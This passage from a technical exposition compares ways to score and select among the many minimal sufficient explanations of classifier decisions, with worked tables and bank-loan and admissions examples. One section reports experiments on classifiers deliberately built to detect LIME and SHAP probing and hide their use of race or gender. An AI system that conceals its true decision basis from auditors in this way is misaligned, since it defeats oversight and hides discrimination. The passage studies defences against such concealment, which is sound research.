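- The responsibility index is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature. It comes from work on measuring the strength of causes.

All three indices are zero for a feature that appears in no minimal reason. For the lender's applicant, all four features have a Holler-Packel index of 1, because each appears in one reason. The other two indices are both 1 for the credit score and the bank balance, and both ½ for age and purpose, because age and purpose form a reason only together.

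The definitions use only the family of minimal sets, so they apply equally well to global reasons. For the six-reduct table they give:

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The first index ties features 1 and 2 at the top, the second puts feature 2 ahead, and the third ties five features. But the classifier returns 1 when at least two features are 1, so it treats all six features alike. The differences in scores come entirely from which four inputs can occur. For the five-question bank, where every input is possible, all three indices correctly give the five features equal scores.

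Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties. They also show that some properties can't be combined. No method can guarantee that the scores add up to 1, making each a share of the total, if it also treats features symmetrically, gives zero to features that appear in no reason, and bases each feature's score only on the reasons that contain it. Suppose one decision has the single reason {1}. Feature 1 must then score 1, because all other features score zero. Suppose another decision has the reasons {1} and {2}. By symmetry, features 1 and 2 must each score ½. But {1} is the only reason that contains feature 1 in both cases, so feature 1 should have the same score in both.

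Their experiments use classifiers that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate a feature's importance by running the model on altered inputs. Each classifier is built to detect these altered inputs and classify them using harmless features. It classifies ordinary inputs using only race in the COMPAS data (6,172 criminal defendants) or only gender in the German Credit data (1,000 loan applicants). A good method should therefore rank race or gender first nearly every time. The table shows how often each method did.

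| Data and method under attack | LIME or SHAP | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% |
| German Credit, LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0% | 93% | 87% |

The responsibility index looks best here, partly because it allows many ties. In the first experiment, it also ranked each of two irrelevant features first about 60% of the time, compared with 16% for the other two indices. In at least 52% of cases, race tied for first with an irrelevant feature. Its high score therefore doesn't mean a reader could tell which feature drove the decision.

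The results support the claim that scores based on exact explanations resist this kind of attack. The experiments didn't compare a score with a single minimal reason, so they don't show that a score is better. The method also has to list every minimal reason for each input before computing the scores, which is impractical when there are millions.

### Letting the reader's preferences decide

Another approach is to choose the explanation that suits the reader. Bounia and colleagues give each feature a weight and select the minimal reasons with the highest total weight. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who has no permanent contract (feature 1), is over 50 (2), earns less than 35,000 a year (3) and failed to repay a previous loan (4). The refusal has three minimal reasons: {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}.

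One banker wants an explanation that leaves out age, because the applicant can't change it. The weights 5, 1, 8 and 4 give the three reasons totals of 10, 17 and 13, so this banker gets {1,3,4}, which has the highest total. A second banker cares mainly about the unpaid loan, but it appears in all three reasons, so this preference doesn't rule any out. A third prefers reasons that mention both age and the unpaid loan, and gets {1,2,4} and {2,3,4}. The first and third bankers therefore see no explanation in common for the same refusal.

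Bounia and colleagues also tested the method on decision trees trained on 18 datasets, with up to 250 inputs each. Their weights came from sources such as LIME, SHAP, word frequencies and random numbers. Selecting by weight left far fewer explanations than the full list. To compare two sets of weights, they took the most similar pair of explanations, one selected under each set, and counted the features that differed. On COMPAS the average for local weights ranged from 0.16 to 0.5. Two different minimal explanations for an input always differ in at least two features, so even at an average of 0.5, the two selections shared an explanation for at least three quarters of the inputs.

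This measure can't support the conclusion that the explanations tend to be close together. It uses only the closest pair of reasons, one from each selection, so two selections that share a single reason count as identical, however much their other reasons differ.

The method also works for global reasons, since it only needs weights for features. But because it adds up the weights, it favours the longest minimal reasons when all weights are equal. In the six-reduct table, it would choose {1,3,5} and {1,3,6}. Assigning each feature a penalty and minimising the total would avoid this. It also matters who sets the weights, since a bank that chose them itself could use them to hide a protected attribute.

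### Removing redundant explanations

Some minimal reasons exist only because features depend on each other. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) proposes a way to discard them. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are both minimal reasons. But the second covers only some of the people the first covers, so Cooper and Amgoud keep only the first.

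In general, an explanation is dropped if another covers all the same possible inputs and more. A stricter version of this rule also keeps just one explanation when several cover exactly the same inputs.

Comparing explanations can eliminate a huge number of them. In one example, the classifier returns the value of the last of n features, which is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 21 features, the all-ones input has 184,757 minimal reasons: the last feature alone, and every set of ten of the other 20. Only the last feature remains after the comparison, and it is the only feature the classifier uses.

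The comparison makes explanations harder to check. The task goes from coNP-complete to Π₂ᵖ-complete, as it does with Calautti and colleagues' maximal conditions. Checking only against a dataset takes polynomial time, but the explanations may then contradict each other. For example, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and another that an eagle isn't one, because it lays eggs. These conflict for a platypus, which does both, but the check won't detect the conflict if the dataset has no such animal.

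Coverage can't distinguish between global reasons, because each applies to every possible input. One can instead compare how they divide the inputs into groups, though this adaptation is not in Cooper and Amgoud's paper. A reason is redundant if a second sufficient reason makes fewer distinctions, so that each of the second reason's groups is a union of groups from the first.

In the six-reduct table, {2,4}, {1,3,5} and {1,3,6} each separate all four inputs. {1,4} groups the last two inputs, since they have the same class and the same values on features 1 and 4. {2,5} and {2,6} each group the second and third inputs. The first three reasons are therefore redundant, and {2,5} and {2,6} are equivalent. Dropping the redundant reasons and {2,6} reduces the list from six to two, {1,4} and {2,5}, which still have no feature in common.

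### One formula for all the reasons

For a single decision, a program can avoid choosing among minimal reasons by printing the complete reason, the formula described earlier. Darwiche and Hirth compute it without listing the minimal reasons if the classifier is expressed as a suitable logical circuit. At each point where the circuit branches on a feature, they add the option that the conditions on both branches hold, in which case the feature isn't needed. They then delete every condition that the input doesn't meet.

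For the three-question loan rule, a circuit that starts with income requires low debt or a clean record on the high-income branch, and both on the low-income branch. For the applicant who meets all three conditions, the two changes produce:

(high income and (low debt or clean record)) or (low debt and clean record).

This formula contains all three minimal pairs. Computing it takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, even when there are exponentially many reasons.

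A reader can also use the complete reason to answer "even if" questions. In another version of the admissions example, a rich hometown can help any applicant who passed the exam. Susan passed, has high grades and comes from a rich hometown. Darwiche and Hirth's method shows that the college would admit her even if her grades were low, because she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. This is a second reason for her admission, which a single printed set might omit.

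The construction depends on one input's values, so it doesn't produce global reasons. Their counterpart is the formula based on discernibility sets, which has three lines for the six-reduct table:

- feature 1 or 2;
- feature 2, 3 or 4;
- feature 4, 5 or 6.

These lines show that feature 3 can matter and that no feature is necessary. For the five-question bank at δ = 0.64, one sentence is enough: any two of the five features meet the threshold. Without such symmetry, the formula can be as long as the list.

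### Asking for a different explanation

A reader may just want to know whether another explanation exists. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a query language for such questions. The user specifies the properties an explanation should have, and a program searches for one. To get a second explanation of a decision, the user asks for a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain the first.

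For models such as decision trees, the search takes a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, though each call can take a long time. Arenas and colleagues leave methods for listing and ranking many explanations to future work.

When a query compares explanations, it can also ignore one feature that users may not want to count, such as gender. This favours explanations that contain the feature. If a query about Lisa's admission ignores her hometown, {grades, hometown} counts as {grades}, which is smaller than {grades, exam}, so the query returns {grades, hometown}. This would suit an auditor who is looking for protected features. But since the ignored feature isn't counted, the query can also return it when the decision doesn't need it, so the auditor should check whether the explanation is still sufficient without it.

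The language covers yes/no models and cannot state probabilities or which inputs can occur. It can express a global sufficient reason that holds with certainty on the full input space, but in that case there is only one minimal reason.

The same idea is even easier to apply in the other cases. After printing a global reason S, a program can check, for each feature in S, whether all the classifier's other features, including those outside S, still meet the threshold. If they never do, every feature in S belongs to the core and S is the only minimal reason. Once they do for some feature, deleting more features from that set produces a different minimal reason. This requires at most one score for each feature in S and one more pass of the deletion method.

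Suppose the program has printed {1,4} for the six-reduct table. The five features other than 1 are still sufficient, and deleting the unneeded ones in numerical order leaves {2,6}. A program could therefore always report whether its explanation is the only one and, if not, give an alternative. It could also check whether the features outside its explanation S together meet the threshold. If they do, some alternative shares no feature with S. In the five-question bank, such an alternative to {1,2} exists because the other three features score 0.719, which meets the threshold.

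Even two explanations are not the whole list, so a reader who sees only {1,4} and {2,6} might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores features 3 and 5.

### When many explanations are useful

Some people want the full list because they have to choose which features to measure. For example, a laboratory that can't reliably measure a particular gene can choose from more than 900 signatures for respiratory viral infection that don't include it, whichever gene it is. A researcher who found only one signature would not know about these alternatives.

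A bank can use alternatives in a similar way when an applicant doesn't answer a question, because another minimal reason may still settle the decision. An empty core under certainty guarantees that this works for any single missing answer, as long as only the expected inputs occur. Alternatives also let an adviser point applicants to something they can change, which is why the first banker wanted to leave out age.

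They can help with privacy too. If one global reason under certainty omits sex, the bank can stop recording sex and still make the same decision for every possible applicant. That would be useful to know even if the program had first printed a reason that includes sex. Not recording sex wouldn't make the decisions fairer, because they would all stay the same.
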